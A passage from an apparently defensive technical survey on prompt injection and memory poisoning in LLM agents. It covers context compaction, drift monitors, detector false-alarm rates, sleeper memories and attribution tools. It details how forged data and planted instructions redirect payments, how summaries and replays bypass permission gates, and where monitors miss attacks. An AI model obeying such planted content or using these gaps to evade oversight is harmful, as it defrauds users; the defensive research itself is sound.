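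A correct record of what influenced a claim doesn't show that the claim is supported. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. The email influenced D, but nobody made the telephone call that would justify the word "confirmed". They also found that unreviewed preprints in this field are concentrated in runtime enforcement and the auditing of information flow, and they advise discounting conclusions in those areas more heavily. The zeros for TMA-NM, MemLineage and PPMF all come from the systems' own designers.

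As with FIDES, none of the three systems stops D from influencing an answer. Louck reports that planted memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence, and TMA-NM is deliberately not designed to prevent this. TMA-NM can attach the note's origin to the answer, so the user may at least notice that the answer is based on an email.

### When a long session is summarised

Labels can also disappear within one session, through compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can process, the software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, which put text from documents, tools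 and attackers in the position reserved for the user.

Programs such as Progent read the user's request and write a list of permitted actions before the agent uses any tools. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, the user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the user only asked a question. The session is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a request and permits the transfer.

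Progent normally writes its list once per session, so a later summary can't change it. But with this fixed list, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 two-task sessions. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new list for each request, which raised this to 41 but allowed a summary to change the list.

In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Lists of permitted actions drawn from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the list and 59% when another did. Lists drawn from the user's own words never allowed it. An agent using the summary-based lists completed the attacker's transfer in 33 of 80 trials.

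The models that wrote the summaries were good at recognising planted instructions. In one set of tests, they flagged 219 of the 220 that survived into a summary. Account numbers written as ordinary data mostly went unflagged, and Fei and colleagues prove that no improvement in wording can fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote it, then

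p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how different legitimate and forged records look overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates the records perfectly, TV is 0 and the system accepts both equally often. This bound quantifies the failure that T1 shows is possible for a gate relying on text.

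Their remedy still gives the agent the summary but gives Progent the user's original messages. A program tags each message with a keyed hash when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through compaction. Before Progent writes a new list, a gate checks the tags and the order and number of messages. If any check fails, the agent can't act until the next request. The hash helps here because it protects the user's exact words, whereas D's hash protected a rewrite.

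When the agent worked from the summary in 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, the attacker's action went through seven times without the gate and never with it. The gate also raised the number of user tasks completed from nine to 13, and to 19 when the software presented the summary as a tool result. Fei and colleagues then attacked the gate in eight ways, using 76 banking transcripts for each, and none of the attacks succeeded. A simpler version with only tags accepted old user messages that the attacker had replayed. An origin label has the same weakness, because a replayed message did come from the user. Without the message count, an attacker could leave out a later message, such as a cancellation.

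OpenAI has adopted a simpler fix. Since 15 October 2026, the program that reviews Codex's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues rewrote stored summaries to claim that the user wanted the next payment to go to the attacker's account. The reviewer approved five of 33 such payments before the change and none after it. The researchers' own filter, built on the same principle, matched their gate while the history stayed inside one program, but it accepted messages replayed from a file that the agent could edit.

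The gate protects only what the user has stated. If the user asks the agent to pay the account given in the landlord's notice, the request contains no account number to check, so the system has to verify that the notice came from the landlord.

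## Detecting behavioural drift after untrusted content is read

Once note D has lost its link to the September email, an action gate will let the agent pay the thief's account. But the payment is still unusual because the company has never paid that account before. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with its earlier behaviour could flag the payment without a record of where the account number came from.

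### What the monitor records

The monitor is a separate program that reads a log of every run, meaning everything the agent does in response to one request. Software outside the model writes the log. For an October payment based on D, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | RUN-7714, 12 October 2026 |
| User's request | Pay the paper supplier's invoice |
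| Fragments read | POL-12/3 (7be1…, trusted), REG-880/1 (03fa…, trusted), MEM-304/1 (41a8…, agent) |
| Tool calls, in order | Search policies, look up register, search memory, pay |
| Arguments of the payment | Account ending 52, £2,300 |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the payment |

The identifiers and hashes show which version of each text the agent read. If the company later discovers that C was fraudulent, an investigator can search the log for C's hash and list every run that read it. That search would miss this run, which read only D, unless the log also links D to the email.

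The trust levels show whether a run was exposed, that is, whether its context contained at least one untrusted fragment. The tool calls, arguments and outcome show what the agent did. The monitor can use these records to test whether the agent behaves unusually more often in exposed runs than in other runs.

Like the program that assigns the labels, the monitor has to stay outside the agent's context. The agent should not be able to write to the log, and a hash chain makes later edits detectable. If the monitor uses a language model, C could mislead that model too, which is a reason to log C's hash instead of its text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that checks tool calls, has the agent report where each argument came from but does not fully rely on these reports.

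The log also needs an entry for each retrieval. Some agents search their memory with a tool, which leaves a record. In others, the surrounding software finds relevant memories and adds them to the context without a tool call. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, compared the two designs on GPT-4.1. The log showed a memory search before the harmful action in all 80 successful attacks when the agent used a tool, but in none of the 141 when the software supplied the memory, because there was no call to record. Adding the missing entries is fairly simple, because common standards for monitoring software already define retrieval as a separate kind of event.

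### Baselines and drift measures

The monitor needs a baseline of normal behaviour, which it can build from earlier runs grouped by the task the user requested. For each group, it records which accounts the agent paid, which tools it used and how often, and how many runs failed. It then uses normal runs outside the baseline to set an alert threshold, for example one that 1% of them would exceed. The company has to rebuild the baseline after adding a tool or changing the model, because either one changes normal behaviour. If the agent was already compromised during the baseline period, the monitor will treat the attack as normal.

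The simplest measure is whether the agent is doing something for the first time, such as paying a new account, and a single payment is enough to trigger it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules of this kind, including one that requires a known payee, on recorded AgentDojo runs. The rules detected 69.0% to 79.9% of attacks, depending on how the study sorted tools into classes, but they also flagged 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs.

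The study also found that its first rule relied on an untrustworthy field in the monitor's own history. A stricter rule about where that field's information came from stopped the attack the study had tested, without changing either rate. For the payment agent, an account should therefore become "known" only through a trusted source, such as the register or a telephone call to the supplier.

Other measures compare how often the agent uses each tool. Suppose P(a) is the share of action a in the baseline and Q(a) is its share in recent runs. The total variation distance, which Fei and colleagues applied to genuine and forged records, is

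TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum covers every action. It reaches 1 if the two periods have no action in common. With invented figures for the payment agent:

| Action | Baseline | Recent runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the register | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Read an email | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Draft a message | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Make a payment | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

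The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so one action in ten would have to change for the recent runs to match the baseline.

Even if nothing had changed and each action were independent, a sample of 100 recent actions would differ from this baseline by a distance of about 0.06 on average, by chance alone. With 10,000 actions, the average would be about 0.006. Detecting small changes therefore requires many runs.

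The distance also does not depend on the arguments. If the agent makes its usual number of payments but sends one to a thief, the shares stay the same and the distance is zero. A useful monitor therefore has to check payees as well as measure frequencies.

A different approach measures how messages depend on each other. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, studied systems in which information gets lost or misdirected between steps, although every component reports success. Let S be a message that one side receives, A its reply and S′ the next message it receives. Their measure is

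ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the reply tells us nothing more about what comes next, ε is 0. If it removes all the remaining uncertainty, ε is 1. A fall in ε could mean that the system has started to lose or ignore part of what passes through it.

To check that the measure responds to real connections, Hafez and colleagues replaced each reply with one from another turn of the same conversation. The measure fell by 87% to 92%. But they got a clear reading for the model's side in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model, and all 58 came from one author. They did not test an alert threshold, a false-alarm rate or the time needed to detect a change. A low ε would not show whether an attacker was responsible.

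### Comparing exposed and unexposed runs

A drift measure shows that behaviour is unusual. To connect the change with untrusted content, the monitor can compare exposed runs with unexposed ones. Suppose it has logged 10,000 runs and marked some as unusual (all the figures in this example are invented):

| | Runs | Unusual runs | Share unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 2,000 | 65 | 3.25% |
| Unexposed | 8,000 | 95 | 1.19% |

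Exposed runs are about 2.7 times as likely to be unusual. This looks like evidence that untrusted text is changing the agent's behaviour, but the link disappears when we separate the runs by task:

| Task | Exposed runs that were unusual | Unexposed runs that were unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 60 of 1,500 (4%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Office work | 5 of 500 (1%) | 75 of 7,500 (1%) |

Within each task, exposure to untrusted content makes no difference to behaviour. Web research is more varied than office work, so it produces more unusual runs, and it also involves more untrusted pages. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, the task, affects both exposure and behaviour.

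The monitor can correct for the task by calculating how many unusual runs it would expect among the exposed ones if exposure had no effect:

expected = Σ (exposed runs in the task) × (share of unexposed runs in that task that were unusual).

Here that is 1,500 × 4% + 500 × 1% = 65, exactly the number observed.

The monitor should group runs by what the user asked for, not by what the agent did. If a planted instruction turns an office task into a web search, grouping by the agent's actions would count the run as web research. The monitor would then compare it with runs in which web searches are normal, which would hide the effect of the attack.

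Task type is only one possible confounder. Exposed runs may also be longer, involve newer suppliers or use a different model. The company can group runs by these factors too, but each added factor leaves fewer runs in each group.

A real attack can also have too small an effect to detect. Suppose five attacks each produced one extra unusual run. If all five runs were in exposed web tasks, the count would rise from 60 to 65, and a count at least that high would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. If all five were in exposed office tasks, the count would double from five to ten, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The comparison works best for repetitive tasks, where unusual behaviour is rare.

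Comparing runs that read untrusted text with runs that didn't is impossible if every run reads some, as when an agent answers customers' emails. The company could instead compare runs that read different sources, or compare behaviour before and after a particular document arrived. But customers who write on different subjects need different replies, and many other things may have changed since the document arrived. The company could also repeat a single run without the suspect fragment to test whether that fragment caused the behaviour.

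### When most alerts are false

Even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that five of the 2,000 exposed runs contain a real attack, and the monitor detects all five but also flags 1% of harmless runs. This gives

1% × 1,995 ≈ 20 false alarms.

Only five of the 25 alerts are real. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on the share of runs that contain an attack (π), the share of attacks detected (TPR) and the share of harmless runs flagged (FPR):

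precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With a base rate (π) of 0.25%, a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 20% of alerts are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.25%.

Trust labels help reduce false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor that checked all 10,000 runs would raise about 100 false alarms. Limiting alerts to exposed runs removes about 80 of them, but this works only if every attack comes through a fragment correctly labelled "untrusted".

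*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the same problem with real detectors. It first reviewed 11 published evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to show what would happen if attacks were rare.

They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 simulated runs in areas such as email and banking. Two were small models trained on records of tool calls. One counts the tools used and adds ten features of behaviour, such as the length of the run. The other reads the tools in sequence along with those features.

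They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitoring prompt released by Meta. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It shows the model the arguments of each call but not the tools' output. The table gives the results if 2% of runs contained an attack:

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged | Alerts per 1,000 runs | Alerts that are real |
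|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behaviour | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Tool sequence and behaviour | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |

AUROC, the usual summary score, makes these detectors look much better because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.879, yet it produced about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

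Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. At a 2% attack rate, the first detector's precision was 11.7% when Abbasi and colleagues counted only ordinary harmless runs, and 3.9% when they counted only "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often pay new suppliers should expect more false alarms than one whose agents repeat the same few payments.

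A detector trained on one set of runs may also fail on another. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on recorded AgentDojo runs. One that read the full text of each run scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo. It had mostly learned wording left by the scripts that generated the AgentDrift data. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 after training on AgentDojo, so AgentDojo can be learned.

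New tools cause a similar problem. With all tool names hidden at test time, the first detector flagged 65.7% of harmless runs, up from 19.2%. Training the sequence detector on examples with some tool names removed largely prevented this problem. A company that gives its agent a new payment tool should still check the alert threshold on its own runs before relying on it.

AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on past runs, did transfer to AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93 on either model. At a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of its alerts would correspond to real attacks with Llama and 32% with Claude. These results may be optimistic because Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck's prompt. The method would probably also struggle to detect D. The user asked the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent appears to be doing so. Without the correct account number, the monitoring model has little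 basis for flagging the payment.

Leong's results show that an alert needs more evidence than exposure to untrusted content followed by an action. In Leong's control tests, all 289 successful attacks through a memory tool included a memory read before the harmful action. But in tests of 13 models, agents also read their memory and then sent a message in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs, because a useful agent looks up an address before writing to it. If 1% of runs contained an attack, at most 3.85% of alerts based on this pattern would indicate a real attack.

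Checking the recipient as well did not solve the problem. In one test, a rule that checked for unfamiliar outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails, and a rule that required both conditions still flagged 45% of them. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that advice in the current one.

False alarms matter less when alerts are quick to check. Calling a supplier about one payment takes a few minutes, so 20 false alarms in 2,000 runs may be acceptable, but 203 alerts per 1,000 runs would not be.

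### Memories that take effect later

A poisoned memory can stay in storage through many normal runs. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies this as "sleeper memory poisoning". In the attack, a user gives an assistant a document that contains a planted instruction, and the assistant stores a false memory about the user, for example that they always want exported files sent to a certain address. The attacker has no access to the memory store or to later conversations.

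The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it in a new session and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models managed their own memory, they stored false preferences and beliefs in 64.2% to 99.8% of attempts. For memories intended to change how an agent acts, the range was 6.5% to 97.0%, and Claude had the lowest rate.

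For the other two stages, the experimenters placed planted memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. Some requests were related to the planted memory and others were not. The ranges cover the six models:

| Result | Conversation, related request | Conversation, unrelated request | Agent task, related request | Agent task, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
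| System retrieved the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Memory affected behaviour once in the context | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| All three stages succeeded | 41–74% | 0–1% | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The last row shows why a general check on behaviour can miss the attack. The agent nearly always behaves as before on unrelated requests. If the false memory concerns exported files and the user exports files once a month, the monitor may record weeks of normal behaviour before the agent acts on that memory. Comparing the week before the document arrived with the week after would probably show no change.

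The study tested separate sessions but not long delays between them, so it does not show how many planted memories would survive months of updates and deletions. The experimenters also tried some attacks by hand on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi stored it in 22 of 25. The experimenters selected attacks that had already succeeded, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a new attack would work.

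To account for the delay, the monitor has to record exposure for memories as well as runs. If the September email contributed to D, every later run that retrieves D should count as exposed, even if it reads no email. This requires the same links between memories and sources that TMA-NM and MemLineage need.

The monitor could also run a set of test requests after each change to the agent's memory, without allowing any real actions. A request to export a file might reveal the false address immediately. But the requests have to cover the right subject, and an agent with many tools has too many possible tasks to test them all. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that some records look harmless when stored and become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a particular trigger appears. Testing each new memory separately would miss these combinations.

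Pulipaka and colleagues tested ways to stop the assistant from storing the memory, but they did not test a drift monitor. An automatically improved system prompt reduced storage of false preferences and beliefs to zero on Claude and Gemini. On Kimi, it reduced the rate to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 64.6%.

Classifiers applied to a model's internal activations distinguished poisoned documents from harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 for the best single layer. They could raise an alert before the model's behaviour changes, but only a company with access to the model's internals can use them.

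### Gradual changes and single payments

University of Calgary researchers describe in Homeland Security Newswire how they studied the behaviour of poisoned agents over time, using 2,614 simulated sequences that covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks of individual steps alone because their effects appeared in later interactions. This supports monitoring whole histories, but the article is a summary for general readers, so it is weak evidence for how well any particular monitor would work.

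*MemoryGraft* (2025) describes another lasting change, in which an agent retrieves and imitates poisoned records of past experience. The attack needs no trigger, so it can affect ordinary tasks repeatedly. A frequency measure suits this kind of attack better than it suits a one-time attack, because the changes add up over many runs.

Gradual change is harder to detect if the monitor keeps updating its baseline. In another invented example, the share of paper orders that the agent places with one supplier rises by one percentage point a week. A monitor that compares each week with the average of the previous four will measure the same 2.5-point difference every week, even after 30 weeks, when the share has risen by 30 points.

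Comparing the agent with a fixed baseline as well would show the full 30 points, but it would also raise alarms about legitimate changes, such as a supplier lowering its prices. A person therefore has to decide whether each lasting change is legitimate before the monitor accepts it as normal. The hash of the last approved baseline lets the company check that nobody has changed that baseline since.

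A single theft, by contrast, creates no trend. One changed action among 10,000 moves the total variation distance by at most 0.0001. Only a rule about that action, such as an alert for a new payee, is likely to catch it. The alert must arrive before the payment, so the rule belongs in the action gate as well as the monitor.

### Attacks that count as unexposed

A wrong label can hide an attack from the comparison and also make untrusted text look harmless. If D is wrongly given the agent's trust level, the monitor puts every run that reads it in the unexposed group. In the invented example, suppose five payments based on D raise the number of unusual runs among the unexposed office tasks from 75 to 80 of 7,500. The unexposed rate then rises from 1% to 1.07%, slightly worse than the exposed rate, which stays at 1%.

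The same happens if a thief takes over a trusted source. Unusual behaviour in unexposed runs therefore deserves investigation too, although limiting alerts to exposed runs kept false alarms down. One compromise is to review only consequential actions in unexposed runs, such as first payments to an account.

The monitor can still detect a new payee in these runs, because that measure does not use the label, but it cannot show which text was responsible. *Ghost in the Agent* similarly distinguishes flagging a suspicious action from finding the source that led to it. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to connect the two by estimating how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in behaviour.

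No known published study tests provenance labels, content hashes and a drift monitor together. *Agent-Sentry* comes close in some respects, since it combines the origin of each argument with patterns from recorded runs, but it decides whether to allow individual calls rather than measuring drift over time. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for tracing what agents do and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. Existing results therefore do not show how many attacks a monitor would catch after labels and hashes had failed, or how many false alarms it would add.

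## Finding which fragment influenced an action

When a monitor flags the October payment to the account ending 52, the log shows that the agent had read the finance policy (A), the supplier register (B) and its own note (D). It does not show which of them led the agent to that account. If an investigator removes the wrong one, the agent may pay the thief again next month.

A fragment in the context may have no effect. A program might retrieve 15 fragments for a question that only one of them answers. Shared wording doesn't prove influence, because the agent may have taken an invoice number from the user's request even if the same number appears in an email. A fragment can also influence an action that contains none of its words. For example, an email claiming that the supplier register is out of service could make the agent rely on D, though nothing from the email appears in the payment.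 *Ghost in the Agent* calls this implicit control influence.

The investigator therefore has to work out what the agent would have done without the fragment. They can rerun the agent without it, estimate the fragment's influence from the model's attention, or reconstruct that influence from a graph of the run.

### Running the agent again

The most direct test is a counterfactual rerun:

1. The program restores the context exactly as it was before the payment.
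2. It replaces D with a neutral sentence such as "No relevant information found."
3. The agent chooses its next action, with the payment tool disconnected so that no money moves.
4. The program compares the new action with the original one.

If the agent now pays the account ending 76, which is the one in the register, D influenced the choice of account.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun can mislead. The influence of a fragment f on an action a is better defined as a difference between two probabilities:

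influence = P(a | all fragments) − P(a | all fragments except f).

Suppose the agent pays the account ending 52 in 60% of runs with all three fragments and never pays it without D (these figures are invented). Removing A leaves the rate at 60%. But if the investigator reran the agent only once without A, there would be a 40% chance that it did something else, and the investigator would then wrongly blame the finance policy.

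Repeating the test reduces this risk. With 10 runs of each version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 43 percentage points for A. With 50 runs of each, this falls to about 19 points, well below D's true influence of 60. Testing all three fragments would take 200 runs, 50 with the full context and 50 with each fragment removed.

### Two fragments that each suffice

Removing one fragment at a time fails when another fragment contains the same information. Suppose the agent reads both C and D, and both give the account ending 52:

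| C in the context | D in the context | Account paid |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ending 52 |
| No | Yes | Ending 52 |
| Yes | No | Ending 52 |
| No | No | Ending 76 |

Removing only C or only D doesn't change the action, so the formula above gives both an influence of zero. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness of "leave-one-out" tests. Testing each fragment on its own would identify both C and D here, but it fails if the agent pays only when it has both, for example because C gives the account number and D says that someone has confirmed it.

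The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, covers both situations. It averages what a fragment adds over every order in which the program could add the fragments. In the table, C changes the payment if the program adds it before D, and changes nothing if the program adds it after D:

Shapley value of C = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

D also gets ½. If the agent needs both fragments, each one changes the payment only when the program adds it last, so each again gets ½. The drawback is the number of tests, because n fragments have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Fifteen fragments have 32,768 combinations, and each may need repeated tests to allow for chance. In practice, programs test a random sample of them.

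Provenance labels offer a solution that takes less computation. If the records link both C and D to the same sender, the program can remove everything from that sender at once and check whether the payment changes. But the link between D and its source is often missing.

### Influence that the user wanted

In a normal run, the register determines which account the agent pays, so removing B would change the payment too. A genuine invoice should also influence the amount. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns in its title that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

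A rerun can show that a fragment influenced the payment, but the company still needs trust labels and a policy to decide whether that influence was allowed. Testing each argument of the payment separately also helps, since the policy may allow an email to supply one argument but not another.

### Hiding the user's request instead

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the test by keeping the retrieved text and hiding the user's request. A successful prompt injection makes the agent's next action depend mostly on the retrieved text, so the agent should take much the same action without the request.

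Suppose the user asks for a summary of this month's invoices, and C contains an instruction to pay £900 to the account ending 52. At each step, MELON gives the model a second prompt that contains all the tool outputs so far but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the model proposes the £900 payment anyway, MELON stores that call in a cache. It then compares every call c in the real run with every stored call h, and raises an alert if

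sim(c, h) > θ,

where sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings and θ is a threshold.

The cache is needed because the two runs may reach the payment at different times. The real agent might finish the summary before paying, while the copy, which has no other task, pays at once. An injection that fails to sway the real agent raises no alert, because the real run contains no matching call.

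Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and an additional defensive prompt, attacks succeeded 0.32% of the time and the agent completed 68.72% of the user's tasks. MELON runs a second prompt at each step, which roughly doubles the number of model calls.

MELON detects an attack but does not identify which fragment caused it, because it puts all the tool outputs into one prompt. It would also miss C if C contained only a false account number, since there would be no instruction for the copy to carry out. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the copy may follow them too, which would cause a false alarm.

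*CausalArmor* (2026) measures how much each part of the context influences an action by removing the parts one at a time. It does this only when the agent is about to take a privileged action. If an untrusted part influences the action more than the user's request does, CausalArmor sanitises that part. An attacker could try to evade this by sending the same instruction in two emails, so that removing either one has little effect. A false account number might also get through if the user asked for a payment, because the request would still strongly influence the action.

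*AttriGuard* (2026) also looks for the cause of a tool call instead of judging whether a text looks malicious. In one of its examples, a text with no obvious injection wording got past an existing detector and could lead an agent to leak data.

### Reading influence from attention

Wang, Geng and colleagues' method, AttnTrace, needs far fewer model runs. It starts with a context and an output that is already known to be wrong, then measures the model's attention to each fragment while producing that output.

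Averaging attention over a whole fragment can hide a few tokens that receive a lot of it. Suppose D has 400 tokens. The eight tokens in the account number each receive an attention weight of 0.05, and the rest receive 0.0001 (invented figures). The average is about 0.0011, so a harmless fragment with a weight of 0.0012 on every token would score slightly higher. AttnTrace therefore averages only the tokens with the highest weights. With the top eight, D scores 0.05 and the harmless fragment still scores 0.0012.

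Duplicate information can distort this measurement too, because C and D may split the model's attention. AttnTrace repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context and averages the results. If each subset contains half the fragments, C is missing from about half of the subsets that contain D, so attention is not split between C and D in those subsets.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, AttnTrace had precision and recall of 0.95. TracLLM, an earlier method that reruns the model on altered contexts, scored 0.80 on both. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM.

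The method requires access to the model's attention weights. For models available only through an API, Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in. The method then identifies the text that would lead the stand-in to the wrong output, which may differ from the text that caused the original model's error.

### From a fragment to a few words

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin (proposed in *Who Taught the Lie?*) also trace wrong answers back to poisoned text, but they work only on RAG systems. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) reports that such methods return a list of suspicious passages, and that researchers usually test them only on whether they pick the right ones. An operator can then delete a whole fragment of useful information because of a single false sentence.

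Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, tries to find the exact words. It works in two passes:

1. While the RAG system runs normally, RAGCharacter logs the question, the answer and the exact text of the fragments used.
2. After someone reports a wrong answer, it selects suspicious stretches of text from those fragments, masks them and runs the question again to see whether the wrong answer disappears.

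The method needs the log and the ability to query the model, but not access to its internals, so it can work with rented models. Its main drawback is the repeated queries, which the operator can limit. Cui and Liu tested it on two question sets with five kinds of attack and six models. On a benchmark they designed themselves, they report that it had the best overall balance between finding the planted words and not flagging the text around them.

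These methods begin with a wrong answer. To use them on the supplier payment, someone first has to notice that the account is wrong.

### Agent-Sentry's record of each argument

A provenance graph shows how information moved through a run. Each tool call is a node, and an arrow connects it to any later call that used its output. For the October payment, one arrow might run from the memory search that found D to the account number in the payment.

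*Agent-Sentry* builds such a graph as the agent works and checks each action before it runs. The agent has to report the source of each argument and whether it copied the value, derived it or made it up. If it attributes an account number to the user but the exact number appears in an email, the program detects the mismatch.

The action then goes through up to three layers:

- The structural layer compares the graph with those of earlier harmless and attacked runs. One version uses decision trees trained on 17 features, and the other uses rules built from 11 hand-written checks. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
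- The argument layer looks at ambiguous actions. It allows known values from trusted sources, such as an account that the agent has paid before and that came from the register.
- A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request and short excerpts of the untrusted text.

The paper's abstract reports that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. Those figures come from rules fitted to the same runs on which the researchers tested them. The results on runs held back for testing are a better guide:

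| Test | Trees: harmless runs allowed | Trees: attacks blocked | Rules: harmless runs allowed | Rules: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own larger benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 69.1% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after fitting only on the larger benchmark | 64.4% | 90.9% | 79.1% | 95.0% |

The trees did worse on AgentDojo and AgentDyn partly because those tests supplied only 126 harmless runs. In the last row, the system also received unfamiliar requests, such as "read this file and pay the bill", in which all the details come from untrusted text. A company that deploys Agent-Sentry on a new agent should therefore expect it to block many legitimate actions until it has enough examples.

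The first two layers take under 10 milliseconds per run. Each call to the judge takes 1.2 seconds, but on the larger benchmark only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge with the trees, and 31.0% with the rules.

The researchers acknowledge that the judge will not reliably block a fake invoice that looks genuine but contains the attacker's account number. C may be that kind of document. D could be even harder to catch if a company classed the agent's memory as a trusted source, because that would hide the email behind D.

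### ProvenanceGuard and honest mistakes

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which also runs before each consequential action. It targets misunderstandings rather than attacks. A language model checks whether the tool suits the task, whether each argument follows from the request or earlier tool outputs, and whether the request could reasonably mean something else. The model does not see the proposed action during the last check, so it cannot simply justify the agent's choice.

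ProvenanceGuard does not rank its sources by trust. If the agent took the account number from C, the argument would pass, because C is an earlier tool output that contains the number. The last check might still stop the payment, because the register supports a different account. The model could then treat both payments as possible and prompt the user to choose the correct one.

ProvenanceGuard was tested with 11 models. On requests that lacked necessary information, it missed 2.1% of runs with a wrong action, compared with 44.3% for a model that judged each action in a single step. On a set of office tasks, it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4% for the single-step model. It also stopped 14.5% of correct runs in the first test, though there were only 34 of these, and 13.0% of successful runs in the office test. None of the tests included prompt injections, so they do not show how well it would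 resist an attacker.

### NeuroTaint's search for hidden influence

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the log after a run finishes. It stores source labels with each note in the agent's memory and restores them when the agent retrieves the note. If NeuroTaint had been running in September, its graph could have connected the email to D and then to the October payment.

To find out whether untrusted text reached an action, the program first looks for visible traces. It adds a random marker to each tool output and checks whether the marker appears in the action. It has to check the fragment's hash before adding the marker, because the marker changes the text. It then looks for copied words and similar meaning, comparing the action with both the whole source and smaller pieces of it.

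If these searches find nothing, NeuroTaint checks for implicit influence. It gives a language model the original history and a version with the untrusted text replaced, and has it predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action. The agent is not rerun, and the model's stated confidence is not a measured probability. NeuroTaint also tests one source at a time, so it could miss the influence of two emails if either alone would have led to the action.

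The researchers compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios that they wrote themselves. In half of them, untrusted text was supposed to influence the action. The table shows the main groups:

| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text influenced the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Untrusted text crossed sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
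| The agent reworded untrusted text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| No influence, ordinary case | 140 | 1 | 94 |
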